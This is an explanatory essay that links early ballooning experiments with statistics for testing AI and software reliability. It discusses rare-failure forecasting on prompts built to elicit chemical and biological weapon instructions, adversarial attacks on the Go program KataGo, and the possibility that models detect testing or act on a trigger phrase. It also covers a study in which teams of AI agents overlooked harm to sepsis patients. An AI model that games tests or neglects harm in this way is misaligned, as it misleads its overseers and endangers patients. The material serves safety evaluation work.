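The report of a gas half as heavy as air led Charles to hydrogen before anyone in Paris had seen a Montgolfier balloon. In Figuier's account, Charles reasoned that if such a gas could lift a balloon, hydrogen would do it much better, since it weighs about a fourteenth as much as air.

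Cavallo, in *The history and practice of aerostation*, writes that the Parisians had ruled out hydrogen as Montgolfier's gas. Other accounts, including the one in Distillations, say that Charles assumed it was hydrogen. The gas was reported to be half as heavy as air, which seems to favour Cavallo, because hydrogen is far lighter than that. But a bag that held slightly more hydrogen than air would also weigh about half as much as a bag of air, and the brothers' own paper bags had let hydrogen out and air in, so a chemist could have read the report either way. The 1911 *Britannica* says that the first proposal in Paris was to copy Montgolfier's process and that Charles suggested hydrogen instead. If so, Charles saw hydrogen as an alternative to Montgolfier's gas, and Cavallo and Figuier are probably right.

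Charles's reasoning was sound even though the report was wrong. The Annonay balloon held no special gas, and its contents must have weighed more than half as much as the same volume of air. But his reasoning depended only on two true premises, that a light enough filling lifts a bag and that hydrogen is lighter than whatever had filled that balloon. His own balloon was about 13 feet across and displaced about 88 pounds of air. Filled with pure hydrogen, it would have had about 82 pounds of lift, some of it needed to carry its own skin. With a gas half as heavy as air it would have had 44 pounds, and with air at 150 °C only 28. The false report therefore made hydrogen seem to give less than twice the lift of Montgolfier's gas, when it actually gives almost three times the lift of air at that temperature. The error happened to be safe because it understated hydrogen's advantage. If the reports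 had described the filling as heavier than it was, Charles might have expected too much from hydrogen, though it would still have worked.

The harder problem was making enough hydrogen. Figuier describes a barrel of water and iron filings with two holes in the top, one for pouring in sulphuric acid and one for a leather tube that led to the balloon. The reaction produced enough heat to turn much of the water to steam, which left the barrel with the gas. According to Distillations, which identifies the acid as hydrochloric, the Roberts also built a sort of bureau with iron-lined drawers to speed up the process, but it did not work properly, and the team went back to the barrel. Filling began on 23 August and took days.

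The balloon that Charles released on 27 August stayed up for about three quarters of an hour, in the rain, and came down some 15 miles away. It had no fire, and it flew more than four times as long as the balloon at Annonay. A bag of real light gas evidently kept its lift without a fire, which might have made people wonder whether Montgolfier's gas was a gas at all. But Charles had changed the envelope as well as the gas. His balloon was made of silk varnished with rubber, whereas Étienne's was made of cloth and paper held together with buttons, so people could still blame the shorter flight on gas leaking through the buttonholes. If anything, Charles made the gas theory more believable. He had shown in public that a light gas could lift a balloon, and it was natural to suppose that the Montgolfiers had done the same with a heavier gas.

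### Heat without smoke

Finding out whether smoke or heat lifted the balloons required a discriminating test, an experiment whose expected result depends on which of two rival explanations is right. The two obvious tests were to fill a bag with cold smoke or to heat the air in a bag without burning anything.

Cavallo explained the lift with a paper cone held point upwards over a candle. The candle warms the air in the cone, and the cone tends to rise. He wrote that the colder air outside pushes the hot air up towards the point, which keeps it from falling out of the open bottom. In his account, the hot air would escape only if someone turned the cone over, as a bubble escapes from an upturned glass under water when the glass tilts. This explains well why a balloon can have an open mouth, but it is a weak test of the gas theory. Although a candle makes much less smoke than damp straw, it is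 still a fire, and a believer in that theory could say that it gave off a little of the gas.

An accident at Dijon came closer. It involved the hydrogen balloon in which common air, put in for a trial, had grown so warm outdoors. At about noon on 30 May, probably in 1784, the balloon escaped from the two men holding it, carried off about 65 pounds of cords and fittings, and passed over some houses before people caught it 250 yards away. There was no fire, so smoke cannot have lifted it. But the strong wind probably helped, because at the temperatures recorded there, a globe would have had to be about 30 feet across to lift 65 pounds, even if its skin weighed nothing.

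Saussure tested a balloon without fire or wind. Figuier writes that Saussure wanted to end a dispute among physicists over what lifted the Montgolfier balloons. He put a white-hot soldering iron inside a small paper balloon that was open at the bottom, and the balloon swelled and rose to the ceiling.

The setup kept the paper bag, the open mouth and the hot air, but left out the straw, wool, flame and smoke. On the heat theory the balloon should rise, and on the gas theory it should stay where it was, because iron does not burn like straw and gives off no smoke. Suppose the observer who favoured gas at four to one gave the balloon a 90 per cent chance of rising if heat was the cause and a 5 per cent chance if gas was, to allow for experimental error. When the balloon rises, the likelihood ratio is 18, and the odds move from four to one for gas to four and a half to one for heat, a larger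 shift than any number of ascents over a smoky fire could have produced.

Figuier gives no measurements, but the result is plausible. A 200-gram piece of white-hot iron holds enough heat to warm a cubic metre of air by 50 degrees, even if half the heat is lost. The warmed air can lift about 180 grams, which is more than a skin of thin paper weighs. A defender of the gas could have objected that the iron might scorch the paper and make smoke, which is presumably one reason Saussure was careful. The defender could also have pointed out that hot iron makes hydrogen from water vapour, but even if the iron had converted all the moisture in the balloon's air, the hydrogen would have supplied less than a tenth of the lift.

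Figuier concludes that heat was the only cause, which goes slightly too far. Saussure showed that heat was enough to lift a small balloon. To show that smoke added nothing, he would have had to compare two balloons at the same temperature, one with smoke and one without. Still, once hot air could explain the lift, there was little reason to keep believing in a second cause.

The date of Saussure's experiment is uncertain. Figuier puts it in "the following year", which means 1784 if he was counting from the public flights, while Wonders of World Aviation gives 1785. The earlier date is more likely. Faujas de Saint-Fond's *Première suite de la description des expériences aérostatiques de MM. de Montgolfier*, published in 1784, lists on its title page memoirs by the Montgolfiers and the comte de Milly on the expansion of air and on the simplest and least dangerous ways to raise or lower the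 heat at will. This does not date the experiment, but people writing about how to control the heat had at least begun to treat it as what mattered.

The right explanation also let designers calculate what would have taken them a long time to learn from practice with smoky fires. *Aerostation* calculates that 500 cubic feet of air, only one degree warmer than its surroundings, has a lift of nearly an ounce. A balloon 16 times as large would lift nearly a pound but need only about six times as much cloth. A big enough balloon can therefore fly on very little heat, which allows a smaller fire and makes it less likely that the fire will burn the cloth, as it did over Paris in November 1783. Someone who thought of the fire as a source of gas would not have expected a balloon to fly on a few degrees of warmth.

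Saussure's experiment was itself a behavioural test. He changed what he put under the paper balloon and watched whether it rose, without analysing the air inside. The earlier trials were also behavioural tests, but they failed to correct the theory because they never varied smoke and heat separately. In the same way, the chest X-ray network might rely on the lungs or on one hospital's printed mark. Testing it on a thousand more films from the same hospitals will not show which, but covering the mark might do so in an afternoon. Researchers can run similar experiments on the inside of a model. But Saussure knew which two things to separate, because other people had been arguing about smoke and heat for months by the time he heated his iron, whereas whoever tests the network must first suspect the mark.

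## What a run of successful tests proves about the failure rate

A tester who doesn't suspect the printed mark can still count the X-ray network's failures, and a long run without any puts an upper limit on its failure rate. Calculating this limit requires no knowledge of the mechanism, so anyone who wants to approve a system on trials alone would naturally start there.

Suppose a system fails in each trial with the same probability *p*, and no trial affects another. The chance that it gets through one trial is 1 − *p*, and the chance that it gets through *n* in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians usually rule out any value of *p* that would have produced such a clean run less than 5 per cent of the time. The largest value they cannot rule out satisfies (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives:

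Upper limit on the failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Beyond about 30 trials this is very nearly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |
| 30 million | 1 in ten million |

"95 per cent confidence" means that a system with a failure rate above the limit would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of such a run of successes. It is easily misread as a 95 per cent probability that the rate is below the limit. That probability also depends on what one had reason to believe before the trials.

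### Counting the ascents

The accounts describe about a dozen ascents between Avignon and the eve of the free flight. If all twelve succeeded, the failure rate could still have been as high as 22 per cent.

It is debatable whether all twelve trials succeeded. A storm wrecked the September balloon after it had lifted its load, and the one at Versailles flew with torn cloth. Counting the wreck as one failure in twelve raises the limit to 34 per cent, and counting the torn cloth as a second raises it to 44 per cent. Someone who wanted to show that balloons were safe could find a decent reason to leave out both, so testers should decide what counts as a failure before they see the results.

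Testers of language models also have to choose what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses three definitions. The narrowest counts only harmful answers, a wider one adds answers in which the model did not refuse, and the widest adds gibberish.

Testers also have to choose whether to measure failures per demand, which suits an emergency shutdown system, or per hour, which suits a system that controls something continuously. A balloon is closer to the second kind, because the fire can burn the cloth at any moment. Suppose men spent a total of half an hour in tethered ascents in October without a failure (the timed ascents add up to about 20 minutes). The upper limit on the failure rate is then 3/30 per minute, or one failure in ten minutes, and at that rate a 25-minute flight would fail 92 times out of 100. The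 flight was surely less dangerous than that, but half an hour of testing was too short to show it.

### From a dozen trials to a billion uses

To support a failure rate below one in a million, a developer needs about three million trials without a failure. That may not be enough for a widely used system. A model that fails once in ten million uses would pass this test about three times in four, and would then fail about 100 times in a billion uses. Those failures would hardly matter if they were wrong train times, but they would if they were usable instructions for a chemical weapon.

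Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) write in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use answer billions a day. A run of 1,000 queries without a failure is still consistent with a failure rate of 0.3 per cent, which would mean three million failures in a billion queries.

A developer can put a chatbot through three million trials by running many copies at once. Judging the answers is harder, because people cannot read them all. If an automatic grader misses half of the failures, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles.

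### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers faced this problem long before chatbots existed. An often-quoted requirement for airliners allows less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even this rate leaves about a one in ten chance of such a failure somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, so the requirement is not absurd. The software may also be only one of many critical systems on board. Yet by the 3/*n* rule, supporting the requirement through testing would take three billion failure-free hours, or more than 340,000 years with one copy running continuously.

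Littlewood and Strigini preferred to ask how long a system that has worked so far will go on working. If it fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, its chance of surviving *t* hours is e^(−λ*t*). Nobody knows λ. As a rough picture of near ignorance, treat every value as equally plausible before the test. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, Bayes' rule weights each value by e^(−λ*t*₀), so high rates lose most of their weight. Averaging the chance of surviving another *t* hours over those weights gives:

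Chance of no failure in the next *t* hours = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

When *t* equals *t*₀, this is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. Its chance of running for another million hours is about one in a thousand. The version for separate trials gives nearly the same answer. Someone who knew nothing about balloons and saw twelve successful ascents should have put the chance of twelve more at 13 in 25.

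Littlewood and Strigini admit that this starting point is rather unrealistic, since engineers nearly always know something about what they have built. But changing its details does not close a gap of several powers of ten.

Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA, also in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, one copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing, and 10,000 copies running side by side would take an average of 114 years to produce the first failure.

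They also asked whether testers could save time by fixing bugs as they appeared and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure rate per input fell from 98 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent over the first six bugs. On that trend, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required failure rate, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

The one exception was a system that receives an input only once a day but that testers can run in a tenth of a second, which would need 1.3 years of testing. Butler and Finelli set this case aside because flight controls handle ten or more inputs a second. A chatbot that answers separate questions fits the case fairly well, which is one reason to be less pessimistic about AI than they were about aircraft. This reason doesn't extend to an AI agent that works on one task for a day, because each trial takes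 a day too.

### Test miles for driverless cars

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, made a similar calculation for cars. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. Driverless cars would need to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that their death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

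That figure assumes a perfect record. If the cars were 20 per cent safer than human drivers, testers would need about 11 billion miles, or 500 years with the same fleet, to have an 80 per cent chance of demonstrating it. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the equivalent figure for a record with no injuries is only 3.9 million miles.

RAND was asking whether to allow mass use in the first place, and miles driven by a mass fleet come too late for that decision. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, gave this answer when somebody on an engineers' mailing list objected that a bigger fleet would finish the test driving much sooner.

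Driverless cars have now driven those miles. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Its cars had about three crashes involving serious injury or death, 95 per cent fewer than the 58 expected from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. With so few crashes the true rate is uncertain, but at 95 per cent confidence it is less than a seventh of the human rate. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, an earlier and smaller study from IIHS, an American road safety institute, found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile over about 50 million miles.

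This is strong evidence that the cars have been safer than human drivers in the places where they have driven. It does not satisfy RAND's test, even though the totals are almost equal, because the cars were in serious crashes during those miles and Waymo's figures do not separate deaths from serious injuries. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also point to the roads, which are all urban and mapped in advance. Waymo uses the crash record as a check after release and relies on other evidence to decide whether new software is ready.

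### Three assumptions behind the numbers

The simple bound holds if the trials are independent, come from the conditions of use, and test a system that does not change.

Trials are not independent when they resemble one another too closely. If a developer writes 3,000 test questions as 30 variations on each of 100 themes, and the model always handles all the variations on a theme alike, the test contains 100 independent trials rather than 3,000. The upper limit on the failure rate is then 3 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent. Several balloon ascents on one calm October day are not independent either, because they share the same weather.

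Dependence also means that we can't calculate how often two imperfect systems will fail together by multiplying their failure rates. Suppose one input in a hundred is hard, and two programs each fail on a tenth of the hard inputs and on none of the easy ones. Each program fails once in 1,000 inputs. If their failures were independent, both would fail once in a million inputs, but they actually do so once in 10,000, because the same inputs are hard for both. In experiments that Littlewood and Strigini cite, combining separately written programs did improve reliability, but by much less than independence would imply.

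When test conditions differ from conditions of use, the bound on the failure rate applies only to the test conditions. If a model fails on 10% of a hospital's abbreviated notes, and such notes make up 1% of its work but do not appear in its test, it can pass three million trials and still fail once in 1,000 uses. The gap between the failure rates in testing and in use can be even larger if the model can detect that it is being tested.

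The last assumption fails whenever somebody repairs or improves the system. Étienne tested more than one balloon, and the accounts describe only six ascents in the October balloon before November, which gives an upper limit on the failure rate of 39 per cent instead of 22. Even those six came before the repairs on the day of the flight. Littlewood and Strigini note that a software fix can add a new fault, and the possible damage has no upper limit. The only way to be sure from testing alone is to start the count again, and a developer who retrains a model every few weeks would have to do so after each retraining. In practice the old results are still some evidence, but how much depends on how similar the old and new versions are.

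### What else a certifier can know

The bound is based only on the test count, but any sensible person would also consider other evidence. As Strigini says, nobody would develop a car without taking plenty of precautions, so it is more useful to ask how much the test driving adds to the confidence those precautions already justify.

A run of successful tests adds little evidence when the failures that matter are very rare. Suppose an inspector thinks it equally likely that a system never fails, fails once in 1,000 uses, or fails once in ten million. She runs 10,000 tests without a failure. A system that fails once in 1,000 uses would have only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of passing them all, so she can practically rule out that rate. But a system that fails once in ten million uses would have a 999 in 1,000 chance of passing. She therefore has almost no more reason than before to think that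 the system never fails rather than that it fails once in ten million uses.

In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, a system runs for 1,000 hours without failing. To conclude that it has an even chance of lasting a million more, an observer must have given it a 46 per cent chance before the test began. The test therefore added only four percentage points to the observer's confidence.

Experience with earlier products can provide evidence about a new product's failure rate. If a development method has met a standard *n* times out of *n*, and all success rates were considered equally likely beforehand, the chance that it will meet the standard again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After five successful models, that chance is six in seven, provided that the next model resembles the last five. This condition is hard to meet because AI developers often build a new model so that it can do more than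 earlier ones. Knowledge of the mechanism could also provide evidence, and could in principle rule out failures that no feasible number of trials would reveal.

Heavy use is another way to find the failure rate. A model used a billion times a day reaches three million uses in about four minutes, so its true failure rate soon becomes clear if somebody reliably notices the failures. But users bear the risk in the meantime, and a chatbot's bad answer is easier to overlook than a car crash. Releasing the model to a few people first gives the developer a chance to stop before a rare failure has happened many times, though it does not make the failure less likely per use.

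A developer can also draw test cases from past use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes OpenAI's method, which takes conversations that users had with earlier models, removes identifying details, and has the new model write the next reply. Reviewers then check the replies. This makes the trials much more like real use, and the developer can publish an expected failure rate and compare it with what happens after release. The method has most trouble with models that use tools, because the tester may have to rebuild the files or websites that the original model was working with. A failure that occurs less than once in n conversations will also usually be missing from a sample of n.

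### Forecasting failures from near misses

A balloon crew that checks the cloth for scorch marks after every ascent learns more than one that records only whether the balloon came down in one piece. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI company Anthropic, apply the same idea to language models. A model chooses its words partly at random, so a query that gets a harmless answer once might get a harmful one on another try. They call the chance of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability. A thousand queries that all got harmless answers still have different elicitation probabilities, and the largest ones show how close the model came to failing.

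The forecast extends the pattern in those largest values. Suppose the riskiest query in a hundred has a one in a million (10⁻⁶) chance of producing the harmful answer, and the riskiest in a thousand has a one in ten thousand (10⁻⁴) chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes it will shrink by another third with each tenfold increase in queries. The riskiest query in ten thousand would then have about a one in 460 chance, and the riskiest in a hundred thousand about one in 60. In practice, the researchers fit the trend to the ten highest values in the test.

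They tried this on queries designed to get instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the largest risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 86 per cent of the time. Across their tests of this kind, the forecast was too low, and so falsely reassuring, 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that extrapolated from the average query.

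This is the best reply to the zero-failure bound, because it gets information out of a test with no failures. But the experiments covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries, while going from 1,000 test queries to a billion uses is a millionfold increase. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to continue at larger scales, but checking would take millions to billions of queries. They also drew the test queries and the later ones from the same source, whereas real attackers change their approach when one fails.

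*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) adds another way to find rare failures, by estimating the chance of a harmful answer to a given query. It finds that repeated sampling produces at least one harmful answer for significantly more queries than a single try does. One harmless answer is therefore weak evidence that the model will keep answering even that same query safely.

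*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a rare failure in steps. A program finds the prompts that give the most extreme answers, searches near them for prompts that give even more extreme ones, and repeats. If each step keeps the top tenth, three steps reach a behaviour with a probability of one in 1,000. The researchers used this method to estimate how often 12 models produce extremely long answers, sometimes with as few as 200 trials. The program builds its prompts from random numbers, and nobody knows how often real users write anything like them. Eshra and colleagues say their figures do not estimate how common the behaviour is in actual use.

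Such estimates are also hard to compare, because some scoring rules give an infinite penalty to a method that puts the chance of a rare failure at exactly zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a rule that avoids this and can penalize underestimates more heavily than overestimates.

Forecasts based on near misses work only if near misses occur. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini doubted that they did in ordinary software, because a program can work on one input and fail on another that is almost identical. Language models seem to change more gradually from one input to the next, at least in the behaviours that Jones and colleagues measured. But a model might behave well until one phrase appears in a document. If no test query comes close to that phrase, all the measured probabilities could be tiny and the forecast falsely reassuring. Similarly,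 Étienne could have learned about the risk of fire from scorch marks, but not about the effect of rain on paper.

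## Why success in tests may not carry over to new conditions

As a paper maker, Étienne knew what water does to paper, so he could have predicted from its materials that a storm would destroy his September balloon, even without earlier near misses to learn from. The main practical advantage of knowing a mechanism is that it lets people predict what will happen in conditions nobody has tried, which a record of successful trials does not do by itself.

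### Two explanations of one trial

Imagine the Annonay balloon on a 15 °C day, with the air inside at 150 °C. By the formula for lift, it pulls upwards with a force of 132 pounds. A believer in Montgolfier's gas who hung weights on it would measure the same 132 pounds, and could conclude that the gas weighed 68 per cent as much as air. His theory would then fit the trial exactly. Here are his predictions for other conditions, next to those of somebody who knows that the balloon holds air at 150 °C:

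| Conditions | Net lift if it holds hot air | Net lift if it holds a light gas |
|---|---|---|
| The trial, at 15 °C | 132 lb | 132 lb |
| A 30 °C day | 34 lb | 101 lb |
| A 0 °C day | 241 lb | 167 lb |
| Air a fifth thinner, as at about 2,000 metres | 6 lb | 6 lb |
| A balloon twice as wide, with four times the weight of cloth | 3,055 lb | 3,055 lb |

The last column assumes that the gas always weighs 68 per cent as much as the air outside.

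The two observers agree about the effects of thin air and of a balloon's size, because both can be explained by buoyancy alone. According to Cavallo's rule, lift grows with the cube of a balloon's diameter, while the amount of cloth grows only with the square. The rule holds for any light filling.

The gas and heat explanations differ on how the weather affects lift. On a 30 °C day, someone who believed in the gas could load 80 pounds, expecting to have 21 to spare, and the balloon would not leave the ground. Someone who knew about heat could work out that regaining the 132 pounds of lift would require heating the air to about 183 °C, much closer to the temperature at which paper catches fire.

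He could also choose a fuel that nobody had tried. In a passage that *Aerostation* quotes, Cavallo suggests using small paper balloons, raised by burning spirit of wine (alcohol), to find the direction of the wind high up. Alcohol burns with hardly any smoke, so a believer in the gas had little reason to expect such a balloon to rise.

Even a correct explanation can lead people to extrapolate too far. *Aerostation* describes an experiment with paper-covered boxes of different sizes, each hung from a balance over the same candle. The bigger the box, the more weight the candle could raise. The article concludes that at some size the smallest imaginable heat would lift any weight. The geometry is correct, but the cloth of a bigger balloon is under more tension and eventually has to be thicker, and its extra weight cancels the gain. In January 1784 Joseph Montgolfier and Pilâtre de Rozier went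 up from Lyon in a balloon more than ten times the size of the one that had crossed Paris. It flew only a short distance and came down too fast. Bad weather had soaked its paper, so its size may not have been the only cause.

### The hydrogen balloon that burst

Jacques Charles was right about what lifted his balloon in August 1783, but it still came down early. *Aerostation* reports that people attributed the sudden descent to a tear that opened when the balloon reached thinner air. A tear is what one would expect, though villagers at Gonesse attacked the fallen balloon with pitchforks, which probably made the explanation harder to check.

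As a balloon climbs, the air outside presses on it less. If the balloon is full and its neck is shut, no gas can leave, and the silk has to withstand the difference in pressure. At 1,000 metres the outside pressure is about 11 per cent lower than at sea level. The pull on each metre of seam is the pressure difference multiplied by half the radius, so in a sealed globe 13 feet across it would be more than a tonne at that height.

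In 1662, Robert Boyle had published the law relating the pressure of a gas to its volume. Charles could therefore have foreseen the burst, but he apparently did not think to apply the law to a closed bag. Someone who knows why a machine works can still overlook a way it can fail.

Because Charles understood why his August balloon had failed, one failure was enough for him to correct the design. Somebody who knew only that it had failed at some height might have tried thicker silk. Charles's December balloon had a valve at the top and a long silk pipe below to let gas out. After the first flight that day he went up again alone, and without his passenger's weight he climbed to almost 9,000 feet in 20 minutes. The balloon had been slack when it left the ground, but it swelled as it rose. Gas poured out through the pipe, and he kept opening the valve to prevent a burst.

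Even this remedy could fail when a new part was added. In July 1784 the duke of Chartres went up with the Robert brothers in a hydrogen balloon that had a smaller balloon of ordinary air inside it, which they meant to pump up when they wanted to descend. A whirlwind caught them in a cloud, and they cut the inner balloon loose. It fell across the mouth of the vent pipe and blocked it. Then they rose into sunshine, the hydrogen expanded, and they could not push the inner balloon away with a stick. The duke bored two holes in the outer balloon, which tore open for seven or eight feet, and they threw out 60 pounds of ballast just in time to avoid dropping into a lake. The crew understood why the balloon was about to burst, but nobody seems to have foreseen that the inner balloon could block the vent.

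### The crash of June 1785

For his last balloon, Pilâtre de Rozier hung a small hot-air balloon beneath a hydrogen balloon about 37 feet across, so that he could rise or sink by adjusting the fire, without throwing out ballast or releasing hydrogen. According to *Aerostation*, the hot air gave him about 60 pounds of adjustable lift. On 15 June 1785 he left Boulogne for England with Pierre Romain, who had helped to build the machine. The wind turned and drove them back over land. About half an hour after take-off they fell, and both men died.

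Accounts of the cause disagree. In *Aerostation*, people with telescopes saw the hydrogen balloon swell and the two men hurry to let gas out. Soon afterwards the whole machine was on fire, about three quarters of a mile up. Nobody heard an explosion, and the silk kept its shape for about a minute before it collapsed. Marion prints a narrative in which a violet flame appears at the top of the balloon and spreads downwards, and Pilâtre's body is burnt. But he also prints the explanation of Maisonfort, a nobleman Pilâtre had refused to take along. Maisonfort, who ran to the wreck, mentions no fire. He thought that the cord had torn the valve out of the worn silk and that the balloon had emptied.

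These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A torn valve would have released a lot of hydrogen at the top of the balloon. Nearly pure hydrogen burns at the hole, where it meets air, and does not explode. That would fit the flame at the top, the lack of a bang and the silk that stayed full for a minute. Either the fire below or an electric spark could have lit the hydrogen. A leak followed by a fire seems the most likely cause, although it is hard to explain why Maisonfort didn't mention flames if he saw the bodies.

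The combination was more dangerous than either balloon alone because it had to release gas. If the hydrogen balloon was full at take-off, it had to lose about 700 cubic feet of gas by the time it reached 700 feet, and about 4,000 cubic feet by three quarters of a mile. Heat from the fire would have forced out more. The valve that had solved the problem of August 1783 now released hydrogen a short way above a burning grate.

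The builders almost certainly knew about the danger and thought they had dealt with it. Hydrogen was usually called "inflammable air", and *Aerostation* explains that the plan was to hang the fire far enough below the hydrogen to keep the gas out of its reach. Marion also has Charles warn Pilâtre that he was "putting fire beside powder", but this is weaker evidence because Marion was writing 85 years later and gives no source.

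The same article also reassures readers who feared lightning that a spark could not set fire to a balloon without a hole in its covering, because hydrogen burns only when mixed with common air. That is true of a closed balloon, but when a pilot opens the valve, hydrogen escapes and mixes with the air, where a spark could ignite it.

The crash is poor evidence that people must understand a machine before they fly it, because Pilâtre knew his balloon was dangerous. He told Maisonfort that the experiment was too unsafe to risk another man's life. But the government had given him 40,000 livres, the court was pressing him, and Blanchard had already crossed the Channel in January. Meanwhile, rats and storms had damaged the balloon. By that summer both hot-air and hydrogen balloons had carried people many times, and most had landed safely, but none of those flights had tested the two together.

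### Many algorithms behind one score

The Annonay trial had two rival explanations, but a neural network's good test score may have thousands. A training method is underspecified when it can produce many learned algorithms that do equally well on the available tests but behave differently under other conditions.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, most of them at Google, popularized the term "underspecification" in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). The statistician Leo Breiman had pointed out in 2001 that very different models often fit the same data equally well. D'Amour and colleagues showed how much this matters when models are used in practice.

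They introduce the problem with an epidemic. In the standard model, each infected person at first infects β others a day and stays infectious for an average of *D* days. While nearly everybody can still catch the disease, the number of infected people grows at this daily rate:

Early growth rate = β − 1/*D*

With β = 0.2 and *D* = 10, the rate is 0.1, or about 10 per cent a day. It is the same with β = 0.6 and *D* = 2. Nobody can distinguish these two diseases from early case counts, however careful the counts are. But with the first disease, each patient infects two others in all, and the disease eventually reaches about 80 per cent of the population. With the second, each patient infects 1.2 others, and it reaches about 31 per cent.

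D'Amour and colleagues showed the same thing in neural networks by training 50 copies of an image-recognition network on the same photographs, changing only the random numbers used in training. On ordinary test photographs, every copy was right about 76 per cent of the time, and the standard deviation of accuracy across the copies was about a tenth of a percentage point. On pixelated photographs, the standard deviation was more than twenty times as large. Networks trained to detect eye disease likewise performed similarly on images from the types of camera used in training, but their performance varied more on images from a new type.

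In 1783 people had two explanations for one kind of machine, and once Saussure had settled the matter, his answer held for every later hot-air balloon. But the same training program, run again on the same data, can produce a system that works differently. Even if a developer finds that one X-ray network relies on the lungs, the next network from the same process might still rely on the printed mark, so certifying the training method would not be enough.

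D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which deliberately vary a condition that matters in use, such as the camera. These tests help a great deal when testers know what to vary.

### A champion with a blind spot

KataGo, a free program that plays the board game Go far better than any human, had a weakness that its record did not reveal. Go players take turns placing stones and try to surround territory and each other's stones. KataGo learned largely by playing tens of millions of games against itself.

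Wang, Gleave and colleagues took a fixed copy of KataGo and trained another program only to beat it. In their first results, from November 2022, the attacker won more than 99 per cent of games when KataGo did not look ahead, and more than half when KataGo looked ahead far enough to play at a nearly superhuman level. Amateurs easily beat the attacker. It won against KataGo by getting it to end the game too early under a strict scoring rule for computers. Go players objected that people would have counted those games as wins for KataGo.

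The objection does not apply to the attack in the later version, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). The attacker lets KataGo form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring. KataGo plays on as though the ring were safe until it is too late to save it. This attack won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman strength. It is simple enough for a person to learn, and Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, used it to win 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

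Defences have had limited success. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested a KataGo trained on positions with such rings, another trained in repeated rounds against new attackers, and a program with a different type of network. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers won between 78 and 91 per cent of games. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, so the extra training had probably taught the programs to recognise certain rings rather than to judge rings in general.

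Ordinary opponents are unlikely to reach these positions by accident, so an upper limit on KataGo's failure rate based on its ordinary games would be tiny, and it would be correct for those opponents. Someone who only wants a strong training partner has little to worry about. Such a limit is much less reassuring for a system that strangers will try to break, because one person can find the weakness and everyone else can copy the attack.

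### Safe agents in less safe teams

A system can face new conditions even without an opponent. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a file system, and developers increasingly have several agents work together. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams made up of copies of the same model. Like Pilâtre's last balloon, the teams combined parts that had a track record only when used separately.

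In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. The team had a project manager and eight coders, who each wrote one part of the program. The safety score was the share of sepsis patients that the finished program would treat.

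On the sepsis task, programs written by teams of agents using Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, scored about 59 percentage points lower than those written by a single agent. The gap was about 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In another task, the agents built a news recommender meant to attract readers and avoid misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on that task, about 3 points, while the other models lost between 12 and 17. Anyone who had tested teams only on the recommender would have concluded that Mythos Preview loses the least from teamwork, although it lost the most on the sepsis task.

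Srinivasan and colleagues looked for the reason in the agents' transcripts. Agents in teams ran the finished program on real data less often than single agents did, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to try to fix it when they noticed it. They tended to treat anything outside their own part as somebody else's job, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Across the five models, a single agent scored 24 points higher on average than a team. Once the analysis accounted for these three behaviours, the difference fell to about 4 points and was no longer statistically significant.

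Two sensible-sounding precautions, group chats and having agents review each other's work, did not reliably help. The most effective change was to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements first. The explanation does not cover the weights, but it still describes a mechanism in how the team divides its work. It carried over only partly to the recommender, where the same three behaviours consistently accounted for some of the gap in just one model, Opus 4.7.

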